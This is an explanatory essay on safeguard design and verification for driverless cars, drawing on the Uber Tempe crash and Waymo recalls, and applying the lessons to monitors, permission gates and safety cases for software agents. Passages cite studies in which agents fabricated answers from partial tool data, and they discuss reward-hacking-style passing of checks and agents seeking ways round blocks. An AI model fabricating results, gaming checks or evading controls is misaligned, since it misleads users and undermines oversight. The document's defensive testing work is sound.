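Companies that test and run driverless cars have tried most of these safeguards on public roads. When a safeguard fails, US agencies often publish enough detail to show which errors the designers had prepared for.

### Harm when nothing is broken

ISO 26262, the main international safety standard for car electronics, deals with malfunctions such as a failed sensor or a software bug. But a working camera can still fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm of this kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers who follow it look for conditions that expose a limit of the design, such as glare or an unusual vehicle. They try to make the dangerous situations they know about safe, and use tests and road data to search for ones they don't know about. If they can't improve the perception enough,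 they can restrict the system so that it never operates in those conditions. A companion specification from December 2024, ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance for AI components.

National rules differ in when they take effect. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark for authorising vehicles. In the United States, no federal regulator has to approve a driverless car's software before its release. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) usually acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. States such as California issue operating permits, which they can later restrict.

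Narrowing an automated vehicle's operating domain can prevent harm before anyone has fixed the underlying error. NHTSA notes that the domain's limits can cover place, weather and time of day. On April 20, 2026, an empty taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles and began work on a permanent remedy.

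In that case the car detected the hazard but responded too weakly. The new restriction protects a car even if it never detects the water, as long as someone has predicted the flood.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

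| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed she was stationary, then that she would travel along the next lane |
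| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The city later counted pedestrians on that stretch of road for the investigators and found 66 in a day, although a nearby concert may have raised the number.

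The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. At first detection, the car was about 108 metres away and travelling at about 20 m/s, the speed in the earlier stopping example. Even 3.9 seconds before impact, with 74 metres left, moderate braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped it in about 67 metres.

Uber had designed the one-second hold to deal with false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than a set limit, the system waited while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators that it was worried about extreme manoeuvres in response to hazards that did not exist. Such manoeuvres can also cause crashes. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB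 does not report how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking.

The hold suited alarms that would disappear within a second. But when the system recognised a real person late, the car travelled about 19 metres during the hold. The design relied on the operator alone to protect against late recognition. After the hold, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though braking hard could have made the impact less severe.

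The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. The car gave no warning when the hold began. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the recordings that showed whether operators were watching the road, so in effect it relied on operators as a safeguard without having measured how often they would miss a hazard.

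Removing the hold alone would not have prevented the collision. Based on the speeds the NTSB lists, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when it detected the emergency. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching full force would have taken 1.4 seconds. With 1.2 seconds left, the car would still have hit her at about 50 km/h or more.

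Uber had also disabled an independent check, the automatic emergency braking built into the Volvo it had modified, whenever its own system was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided a collision in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so real performance might have been worse.

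After the crash, Uber made its system keep an object's movement history when the classification changed, and let it brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second operator back in each car.

### Waymo's withdrawals from freeways

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. The first two rows of the table come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the last row comes from press reports.

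| Dates | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six in Phoenix, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on June 25 |
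| October 1 to November 9 | Eleven in closed lanes | California banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

A recall of this kind is a formal notice followed by a software update or a change in how the cars operate, and the cars can stay in service. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) corrected an earlier version that said Waymo was taking almost 4,000 cars off the road. Service on ordinary streets had continued throughout.

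California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving took effect on November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles said Waymo cars had repeatedly entered zones where construction workers were present. Three Waymo cars had entered a closure on Highway 101, and another had appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. It covers driverless testing as well as the taxi service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway trips in all its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

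*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that none of the 11 incidents in the November freeway recall caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November, the only remedy available was to keep the cars off freeways. The second recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem Waymo had fixed with a software update before it filed the notice.

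Waymo's June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. All three changes depend on recognising the zone. A car that doesn't recognise it neither avoids it nor slows down, so the reduced speed is not an independent safeguard.

Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures, which can protect a car that fails to recognise the cones, but only at closures Waymo knows about in advance. Another change let remote staff give more help after a car had entered a construction zone, when workers might already be in danger. The new software also responded better to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so this improvement would not apply to a police traffic break on an open freeway.

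The most likely gap is therefore a closure missing from Waymo's information that the car failed to recognise. This is an inference from the June filing, because Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November. Each set of incidents differed somewhat from the one before, which suggests that Waymo had been fixing particular forms of a broader problem.

The incidents were clustered, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on November 9. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure. If the incidents in a cluster happened at the same closure, a rule that closed that stretch of road to the whole fleet after the first one might have prevented some of the others.

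Keeping automated cars off freeways is a safeguard that works even if the cars can't recognise cones. A car needs only a map that shows which roads are freeways, and using one is much easier than interpreting a temporary layout of cones and signs. The restriction also lets engineers look for the cause of the error without exposing more construction workers to it.

But withdrawal moves the traffic to other roads. Suppose a 20-kilometre freeway trip becomes 22 kilometres on city streets, where the crash rate per kilometre is twice as high. The expected number of crashes per trip is then 2.2 times as high. Withdrawal reduces total harm only if the danger from closed lanes is greater than the added danger on the streets. An operator could keep more of the benefit of freeways by avoiding only those with planned or reported work, but would again depend on complete information about closures.

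Withdrawal also needs a condition for ending it. In June, Waymo began returning to freeways nine days after it started installing the new software. California now requires evidence that the correction works, which is a better test than whether Waymo has installed it. The next section takes up the statistical question of how much driving that evidence requires.

### School buses: a fix that may not have worked

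US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car stopped for a bus and then drove around it. NHTSA reports that the car passed close to students who were getting off.

The cause was an interaction between two parts of the software. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Before the release, the feature had not caused this behaviour.

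Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, then formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. The Austin, Texas, school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. But according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service.

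By then the district had counted 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the problem (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*). The count was 23 by late January, and Education Week (2026) quotes a district spokesperson saying that the violations had continued after the recall.

One of the later incidents involved a different safeguard, remote human assistance. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Stopping and requesting help were both correct. Better driving software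 alone would have prevented the error only if it had been confident enough not to request help or able to reject the answer.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the December recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA also wants to know what caused these later incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

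The fix could have reduced incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished correcting it, and the period since then includes about nine months of school. If there were ten incidents a month before the correction and three a month after it, the later period would contain 27 of the 47 incidents, or 57 percent, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70 percent. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to compare the number of incidents per stopped bus that the cars met in each period.

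The later incidents show that the correction did not fully fix the problem. A temporary ban on driving near schools at the start and end of the school day would have been a sensible addition in December. Waymo would have lost a few hours of service in limited areas, but the ban would also have prevented errors by remote assistants there. Waymo could have lifted it after the cars had passed enough stopped buses correctly with human drivers on board.

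### How safe are the cars overall?

These incidents are only part of Waymo's record. The company says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers also mentions. Waymo compares its cars' crashes per mile with estimated rates for human drivers in the areas where it operates. NHTSA put the total distance driven by Waymo's cars at more than 100 million miles by July 2025, with about two million more each week. If the 95 percent figure is right, replacing average human drivers with Waymo's cars would prevent many injuries, even with the errors described above.

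The result depends on the human benchmark. An average that includes drunk drivers and cars without modern safety equipment is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, so researchers have to estimate the true number, although underreporting is less of a problem for serious crashes. Waymo does the comparison itself and has a commercial interest in the outcome. Deaths are so rare per mile that comparing fatal crashes requires far more driving than comparing injuries.

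The larger limitation for a designer of safeguards is that a crash rate leaves out errors that happened to do no harm. The 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn would not have affected it, because the cars hit nothing. The overall rate can be excellent while one type of error remains dangerous to a small group, such as road workers. Waymo's error rate on school buses is also hard to compare with that of human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the Austin bus during the January stop, so the Waymo car's behaviour was hardly unusual. But one mistake in Waymo's software can affect thousands of cars at once.

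Waymo has described separate onboard systems that watch for objects in the car's path and slow or stop the car if the main system fails to react. In the school-bus recall, Waymo argued that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Such a check is valuable and may be one reason these incidents caused no collisions, but a child can step out from behind a bus too close to a moving car for any brakes to stop it in time. The law requires drivers to wait so that the child's safety doesn't depend on their reactions, and a collision check can't replace that safety margin. The check also won't detect that the car has entered a closed lane until something is in the way.

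### What carries over to software agents

In all three cases involving moving traffic, a feature meant to prevent one problem weakened protection against another. Uber's safeguard against false alarms delayed emergency braking. Waymo's cars gave other freeway hazards priority over construction zones, and a feature meant to keep them out of a bus's way made them drive past its stop arm.

Software agents can have the same problem. For example, if a monitor waits for a second alarm before suspending an agent, the agent has time to delete more records. The team should measure that extra damage as well as the false alarms the delay prevents. The school-bus case also shows the risk of upgrades. A rule against keeping customers waiting might be harmless with one model but lead the next to skip an identity check, so the team has to retest old rules whenever the model changes.

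An agent's owner can withdraw its permission for one kind of action, much as an operator can withdraw automated cars from one type of road. If an agent has sent refunds to the wrong customers, its owner can remove its access to refunds and let it continue answering questions. As with a spending cap, the payment system should enforce the restriction. People or other software will then handle the refunds, and the owner has to count their errors too.

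The Austin incident shows that when an agent stops to ask for approval, a person who sees only a short question may confidently give the wrong answer. Someone asked to approve a deletion, for example, needs to see which records would be deleted and whether a backup exists.

An automated car can brake to a stop in almost every driving situation, and doing so usually makes a collision less severe, although a stationary car on a freeway is a hazard. This fallback is harder to copy in AI agents, because stopping halfway through a task can do damage. No single action is safe in every task, so designers need a fallback for each type of task.

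An agent's operating domain is also harder to define. A driverless taxi works on mapped roads, and traffic law requires it to stop for a school bus with its stop arm out. A general-purpose agent may receive a request nobody anticipated, under company rules nobody has written down. Its owner can still define a domain by listing the tools, records and amounts of money it may use, but two requests within those limits can carry very different risks. An agent allowed to edit a customer's address could correct a spelling mistake or redirect an expensive delivery to a thief.

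Companies can reverse many of the mistakes that software agents make, which gives these agents one advantage over automated cars. Uber could not undo the Tempe crash, although it could simulate it afterwards.

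## Verifying that the safeguards hold

California will let Waymo's driverless cars back onto its freeways once the company shows that it has fixed the closed-lane problem. The 11 incidents in the autumn happened within 40 days. If they were independent, 11 days of similar driving without an incident would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen, and about 109 days would show that it had fallen by at least 90 percent. But the incidents came in clusters, so a month without one might only mean that the cars met no difficult closures, and a real test would have to run longer. Road tests are still practical here because the failures were frequent, but rarer failures can take years or centuries to measure this way.

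### What operation alone can show

If a share R of trials must succeed, the number of trials without a failure that gives confidence C is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, applied the exact form of the rule of three to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles if that rate were close to the human one. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to support a claim about injuries.

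The target in the database example is at most one severe loss in 24 months. To confirm this directly, the company would have to go six years without one, and it would probably have replaced the agent several times by then.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much a clean record says about the future. Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and nobody had any idea of its failure rate beforehand. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is then:

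t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of completing the next 1,000 hours without one and a 9 percent chance of completing the next 10,000. Aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, but a system would have to run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of completing another billion. The requirement is not excessive, because Littlewood and Strigini estimate that it still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

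Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject almost two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit, and say that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Faster computers now allow far more simulated testing, but as simulated hours increase, the main doubt becomes whether the software that runs and marks the tests is correct.

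Evidence from before the road test can reduce the mileage. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider engineers who are already 90 percent confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because they have verified a simple emergency system on board. The odds in favour are 9 to 1. If the engineers are wrong, the calculation assumes that the car is only just worse than a human driver, because that is the hardest kind of unsafe car to expose. After n miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of about:

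e^((p − ε)n)

Here p is the human death rate per mile and ε is a hundredth of it. Engineers who start with 90 percent confidence need 69 million miles to reach 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1. If they start with only 10 percent, they need 476 million miles, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's figure, though the comparison is rough because the two methods define confidence differently. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends the same method when prior confidence is high. Somebody still has to justify the 90 percent, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good development practice alone could support such strong beliefs.

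### Testing the safeguards separately

Testing each safeguard separately is much faster because testers can create harmful actions instead of waiting for them. The table applies the formula to the database example.

| Claim | Evidence needed at 95% confidence, with no failures |
|---|---|
| The second check misses less than 24.5% of the harmful irreversible actions that pass the gate | 11 planted cases |
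| The company notices and repairs at least 97.3% of reversible damage in time | About 110 drills |
| Severe losses average less than one every 24 months | Six years of operation |

The 11 cases must all be actions that the gate has let through. With a miss rate of 17 percent, testers would have to plant about 65 harmful actions to get 11 past it.

A test this small would also reject many good checks. If a check misses 10 percent of these cases, well within the limit, it has only a 31 percent chance of catching all 11. A larger test can allow some misses and still give 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 24.5 percent.

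| Planted cases that passed the gate | Misses allowed | Chance that a check with a 10% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 31% |
| 18 | 1 | 45% |
| 24 | 2 | 56% |
| 51 | 7 | 87% |

The team has to decide the number of cases in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough, the stated confidence is too high.

The budget depends on four measured figures: the frequency of harmful actions, the gate's miss rate, the second check's miss rate and the rate of successful recovery. If the team establishes each one with 95 percent confidence, it can be only 80 percent confident that all four are right. For 95 percent confidence overall, it needs 16 clean cases for the second check and about 160 clean drills. The uncertainty in the frequency of harmful actions is easy to overlook. Five harmful actions in one month are consistent with a true average of up to 10.5 a month,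 whereas 60 in a year put the upper bound at about 6.2 a month.

The team can combine the results for each safeguard into a claim about the whole system only if it knows how often the safeguards fail together. It should therefore check coverage, plant errors for each safeguard, run all the safeguards on the same cases, rehearse recovery, and then monitor the live system, in that order. According to the National Academies, the science and practice of testing learned components and the systems around them have major gaps, and most evaluation still focuses on the component's accuracy.

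### Checking coverage

Testers should first measure coverage, the share of actions that go through the gate, because a gate's miss rate means little if harmful actions can bypass it. They can't measure coverage from the gate's log alone, since it contains only the actions that reached the gate. They need to compare it with a record kept where the effects occur, such as the database's log of changes. If they pick 299 changes at random and find a matching gate decision for every one, they can be 95 percent confident that coverage is above 99 percent.

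A random sample can miss a rarely used route, so testers should also make one harmless change through each tool, script and credential available to the agent. In the stress test of Claude Code's auto mode, this check would have found the file edits that never reached the classifier.

They should also break the gate on purpose. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) gave agent software 100 actions with invalid authorisation. A version designed to carry on regardless ran all 100, while a version designed to stop ran none and was no slower.

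### Planting errors

Testers can plant known errors to see whether a safeguard catches them, a form of what software engineers call fault injection. Some of the planted errors need to look like normal results. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered the responses that five agents received from their tools. The agents passed an average of 9.2 out of 10 tests when a tool failed, but only about 4.8 when it returned bad data.

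*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found the same weakness in 2,100 runs with four agents. When a tool returned only part of the data, the agent stated a wrong answer as fact in 38 percent of runs. In one case, the agent received half of a sales file, added it up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the tool refused access, the agent gave no answer or admitted it could not get the data in 78 percent of runs. The agents included older and smaller models, so a team should not assume these rates apply to its own agent.

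Kaynar and colleagues also used the planted errors to test a safeguard. Their first monitor used a language model to judge whether each answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. Rejecting correct answers was its main fault, which a test with only wrong answers would not have revealed. A later version used ordinary code to compare the figures in the answer with the tools' output. Together with supervision during the task, it cut fabricated answers from 17.3 to 10.8 percent of runs and raised correct ones from 45.6 to 56.3 percent.

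Testers must record whether each planted error took effect. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two kinds of fault occurred in only 71 and 74 percent of their trials. The agent never called the tool in question in the rest, so the paper excluded them. If a team ran 110 drills and counted a quarter of them as successes even though the fault never occurred, it would have only 82 valid results. Those would support a recovery rate above 96.4 percent, but not the required 97.3 percent.

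A check can't catch an error before there is evidence of it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had an airline's booking tool falsely report that it had changed a reservation. Agents could discover the error by reading the reservation again, but some did so only after telling the customer that the change had been made. Across all the planted faults, there were 44 runs in which agents relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. In only 17 of those runs did the evidence appear before agents first used the information. In the other 27, interpreting the evidence better could not have prevented the first use, so the remedy would be to require agents to check earlier.

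A team can also plant errors to test its human reviewers. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, the planted command never ran, even if the tester approved it, and each tester saw only one planted command. Reviewers who see many planted errors may start looking for them, and will then appear more careful than they are in ordinary work.

### Running the safeguards on the same cases

To measure shared failures, testers should send every planted case through every safeguard, even if an earlier one has stopped it. In the earlier example, shared failures would cause the second check to miss about seven of the 11 cases that pass the gate, compared with about two if the safeguards failed independently.

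The way testers plant an error can hide this problem. For a car, they might replay a recorded drive, delete a pedestrian from the camera system's output for half a second, and see whether a separate lidar monitor brakes. This tests the monitor's response, but it leaves the lidar data untouched, so it can't reveal a failure that affects both sensors. Testers also have to change the scene, for example by adding fog that degrades both the camera image and the lidar signal.

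The same applies to agents. Inserting a harmful command just before the gate tests whether the gate detects that command, but not whether the gate would make the same error as the agent. A better test of that is to give the agent two databases with similar names and let it confuse them on its own.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for a component and its monitor together: how much harm the monitor prevents, how much harm remains, and how much useful work the monitor blocks. A monitor's accuracy alone does not predict any of them well.

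### Rehearsing recovery

A recovery drill has to test whether anyone notices the damage. A tester could alter a dummy table in the live database without telling the staff on duty, then record when somebody notices and when the correct data are back. Alexey Grigorev's automatic daily restore test would produce 110 results in less than four months, but it tests only the restoration. Testing noticing and restoring separately would also take more trials than running complete drills, because the company would need more than 210 clean trials of each.

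Some drills should interrupt an action halfway. Xu stopped agent software at chosen points, such as just after a database had recorded a change but before the software had noted that the change succeeded. Simpler versions of the software duplicated the action in 117 of 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, while the full version never did.

Another version also avoided duplicates but could not check the database after a crash. In all 100 crashes that came after a change, it could not determine whether the change had gone through. A team that tested only for duplicate payments would have approved this version, even though a person would have had to investigate every such crash.

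The full version completed actions at about one-seventh of the speed of the simplest version. It also marked an action as finished only if there was a record of it, so when Xu prevented that record from being written, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved.

The full version recovered in all 300 relevant trials, but Xu built the whole experiment from 24 cases. If repeats of the same case always end the same way, even 24 successes support only a failure rate below about 12 percent, not the 1 percent that 300 independent trials would support. Likewise, restoring one small table 110 times doesn't count as 110 independent drills. The company should vary the table, the kind of damage, the time of day and the people on duty, and check each time that later work survives.

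### Tests the developers have not seen

If developers keep adjusting a gate to pass the same test, the results eventually reflect only how well it handles that test. A held-out set, which the developers never see, gives a fairer result. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an outside company had tested auto mode with synthetic cases and shared some of them to help Anthropic strengthen the classifier. The company then retested auto mode with cases it had held back. Across the shared and held-out sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

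On the held-out set, the classifier caught about half of the cases it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. This is the better evidence that the improvement extends to new cases, because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to this set. Anthropic warns that 7 percent is not the miss rate in ordinary use, since the testers designed the cases to make the classifier fail. Once developers have seen which held-out cases the classifier got wrong, they need a new set.

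A more serious problem is that training the component against a check can leave only the errors that the check misses. Suppose a coding agent makes an error in 10 percent of its tasks, and automated tests catch 80 percent of those errors. If developers train the agent until its work always passes, the errors that the tests could catch disappear, but the others may remain, in 2 percent of tasks. The agent then makes fewer errors, but the tests catch none of them. Training can also teach the agent new ways to pass without doing the job. Developers should therefore keep at least one check out of training and use it only to measure the remaining errors.

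### A better driver with a less effective monitor

A monitor can become less effective even if nobody trains the component against it. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) demonstrated this in a simulation where a neural network learned to drive a car through a city. A separate monitor, programmed without machine learning, used lidar to detect obstacles and could brake the car.

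The researchers saved the driver at five stages of training and sent each version on 2,400 trips without the monitor. They replayed the same trips with the monitor on, allowing it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Because the replays were exact, the researchers could count how many of each version's crashes the monitor would have prevented. The table compares the second and fifth versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

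| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version drove more safely than the earlier version without the monitor, but with it the car crashed 18 percent more often. At the other three traffic levels, the crash rate with the monitor also rose between these versions, by 4 to 14 percent. Someone who assumed that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39 percent, averaged over all four levels.

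These cars were far too dangerous for any road, and the simulation left out crashes that unnecessary braking might cause. Every version was safer with the monitor than without it, and the fifth version with the monitor was much safer than the first. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect is possible, not as an estimate of how common it is.

### What to retest after a change

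The same thing can happen to a gate. Suppose the database agent makes two kinds of harmful error. The gate misses 5 percent of the obvious ones, such as deleting a production table, and 65 percent of the subtle ones, such as updating the wrong customer's record. The table shows the current agent and two possible replacements.

| | Current agent | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors per month | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
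| Subtle errors per month | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Gate's overall miss rate | 17% | 35% | 50% |
| Harmful actions that pass the gate per month | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Both replacements make two harmful errors a month instead of five. With A, fewer harmful actions pass the gate than before, but still twice as many as expected from the old miss rate. With B, more pass than before, because B makes more of the errors that the gate often misses. The gate is the same in all three columns.

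A miss rate therefore depends on both the safeguard and the component it checks. When the component changes, the team has to measure its safeguards again before relying on the old budget. This requires fresh mistakes from the new component, which the team can collect in an isolated copy of the system. Replaying the old component's recorded mistakes isn't enough, because the new one may no longer make them.

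Some evidence carries over. For example, the company can keep its restoration results if the storage system and the agent's permissions are unchanged. But it has to measure again how quickly people notice damage, since subtler errors may take longer to find. A change to the gate, the tools or the kind of work also calls for new tests, as Waymo's school-bus problem showed.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence from an old version of a car counts for a new version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the distance required in their earlier example.

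| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

Even a 1 percent doubt about whether the update did harm adds more than a quarter to the original mileage. A developer who wants to reuse old evidence therefore needs strong reasons to believe the update did no harm, and a higher average score is not enough.

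### Watching the live system

Severe losses are too rare to reveal a failing safeguard in time, so the team needs to count a more frequent event. In the database example, about 0.85 harmful actions a month should pass the gate, and the later safeguards should catch nearly all of them. These near misses should occur about ten times a year, whereas the budget allows one loss every two years. If they are independent, four or more would occur in a month by chance only about once in 90 months, so four in a month is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. The team can learn little from a month with none, because 43 percent of months would have none anyway.

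A falling count of near misses may also mean that people have stopped noticing them. The team can check by planting a harmless test case every week. If the test cases still raise alarms, the fall is more likely to be real. The team should also track false blocks and how often users switch off a safeguard.

### The safety case

A safety case brings the results together in a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to state their assumptions and explain the remaining uncertainties. For example, the argument for a learned component usually assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are right, so the argument for the whole system has to support that assumption.

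Dong and colleagues recommend monitoring the key figures in the argument after the system goes into use. For this, each assumption needs an indicator that would show it to be false and a response agreed in advance. A safety case for the database agent might include these:

| Assumption | Indicator that it is false | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Every state-changing action reaches the gate | The database log contains a change with no matching gate decision | Close that route until the gate covers it |
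| The gate misses no more than 17% of harmful actions | Four or more near misses occur in a month | Send the affected type of action to a person |
| The second check catches most of what the gate misses | Reviewers approve more planted actions than the test plan allows | Withdraw permission for irreversible actions |
| The company can restore what the agent changes | A restore drill fails | Treat those changes as irreversible |
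| People notice damage within the undo window | A planted change goes unnoticed for half the window | Lengthen the window or lower the cap on changes |
| The agent and its work are the same as in the tests | The supplier changes the model, or a new type of task appears | Keep the old version or restrict the new one until retesting is complete |

The safety case should also name the person who will carry out each response, and that person should not need approval from the team that runs the agent. Otherwise the people who most want to keep the system running will decide whether a warning is serious. Waymo, for instance, decided for itself that its school-bus fixes were sufficient. If it had agreed beforehand to suspend service during school travel times whenever a vehicle illegally passed a school bus after a fix, the next violation would have required a suspension, whatever Waymo thought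 of its fixes.

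## When designing around errors is not enough

A safety case built on measured error rates depends on future errors resembling those in the tests, and on someone finding out when an error does harm. Either condition can fail, and the burden of extra safeguards can outweigh their benefit. In each case below, there is a point at which the owner should take some or all of the task away from the agent.

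| Condition | Sign | Best response | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown error modes | New kinds of error keep appearing | Limits that hold whatever the agent does | The worst outcome within those limits is unacceptable |
| Deliberate attack | The agent reads text that outsiders can write | Remove access that those outsiders should not have | The task needs that access, and the owner can't accept its misuse |
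| Purposeful misbehaviour | The agent looks for ways round a block | Controls outside the model, and monitoring of effects | Those controls might not contain a determined attempt |
| Irreversible harm that nobody notices | A harmful result looks like a good one | Keep the data or the final decision away from the agent | No affordable audit could show that the harm is rare enough |
| Cost | Each new check saves less than the last | Compare it with a better model | Neither brings the harm within the error budget at a price the task is worth |

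### Errors nobody has seen yet

A designer can't size a safeguard for an error mode that is missing from the list of known errors. The National Academies committee says that designers of systems for open-ended environments find it hard to anticipate how novelty will arise. It also says that existing verification methods can't scale up to give meaningful guarantees for the largest models, so nobody can prove that a list of those models' errors is complete.

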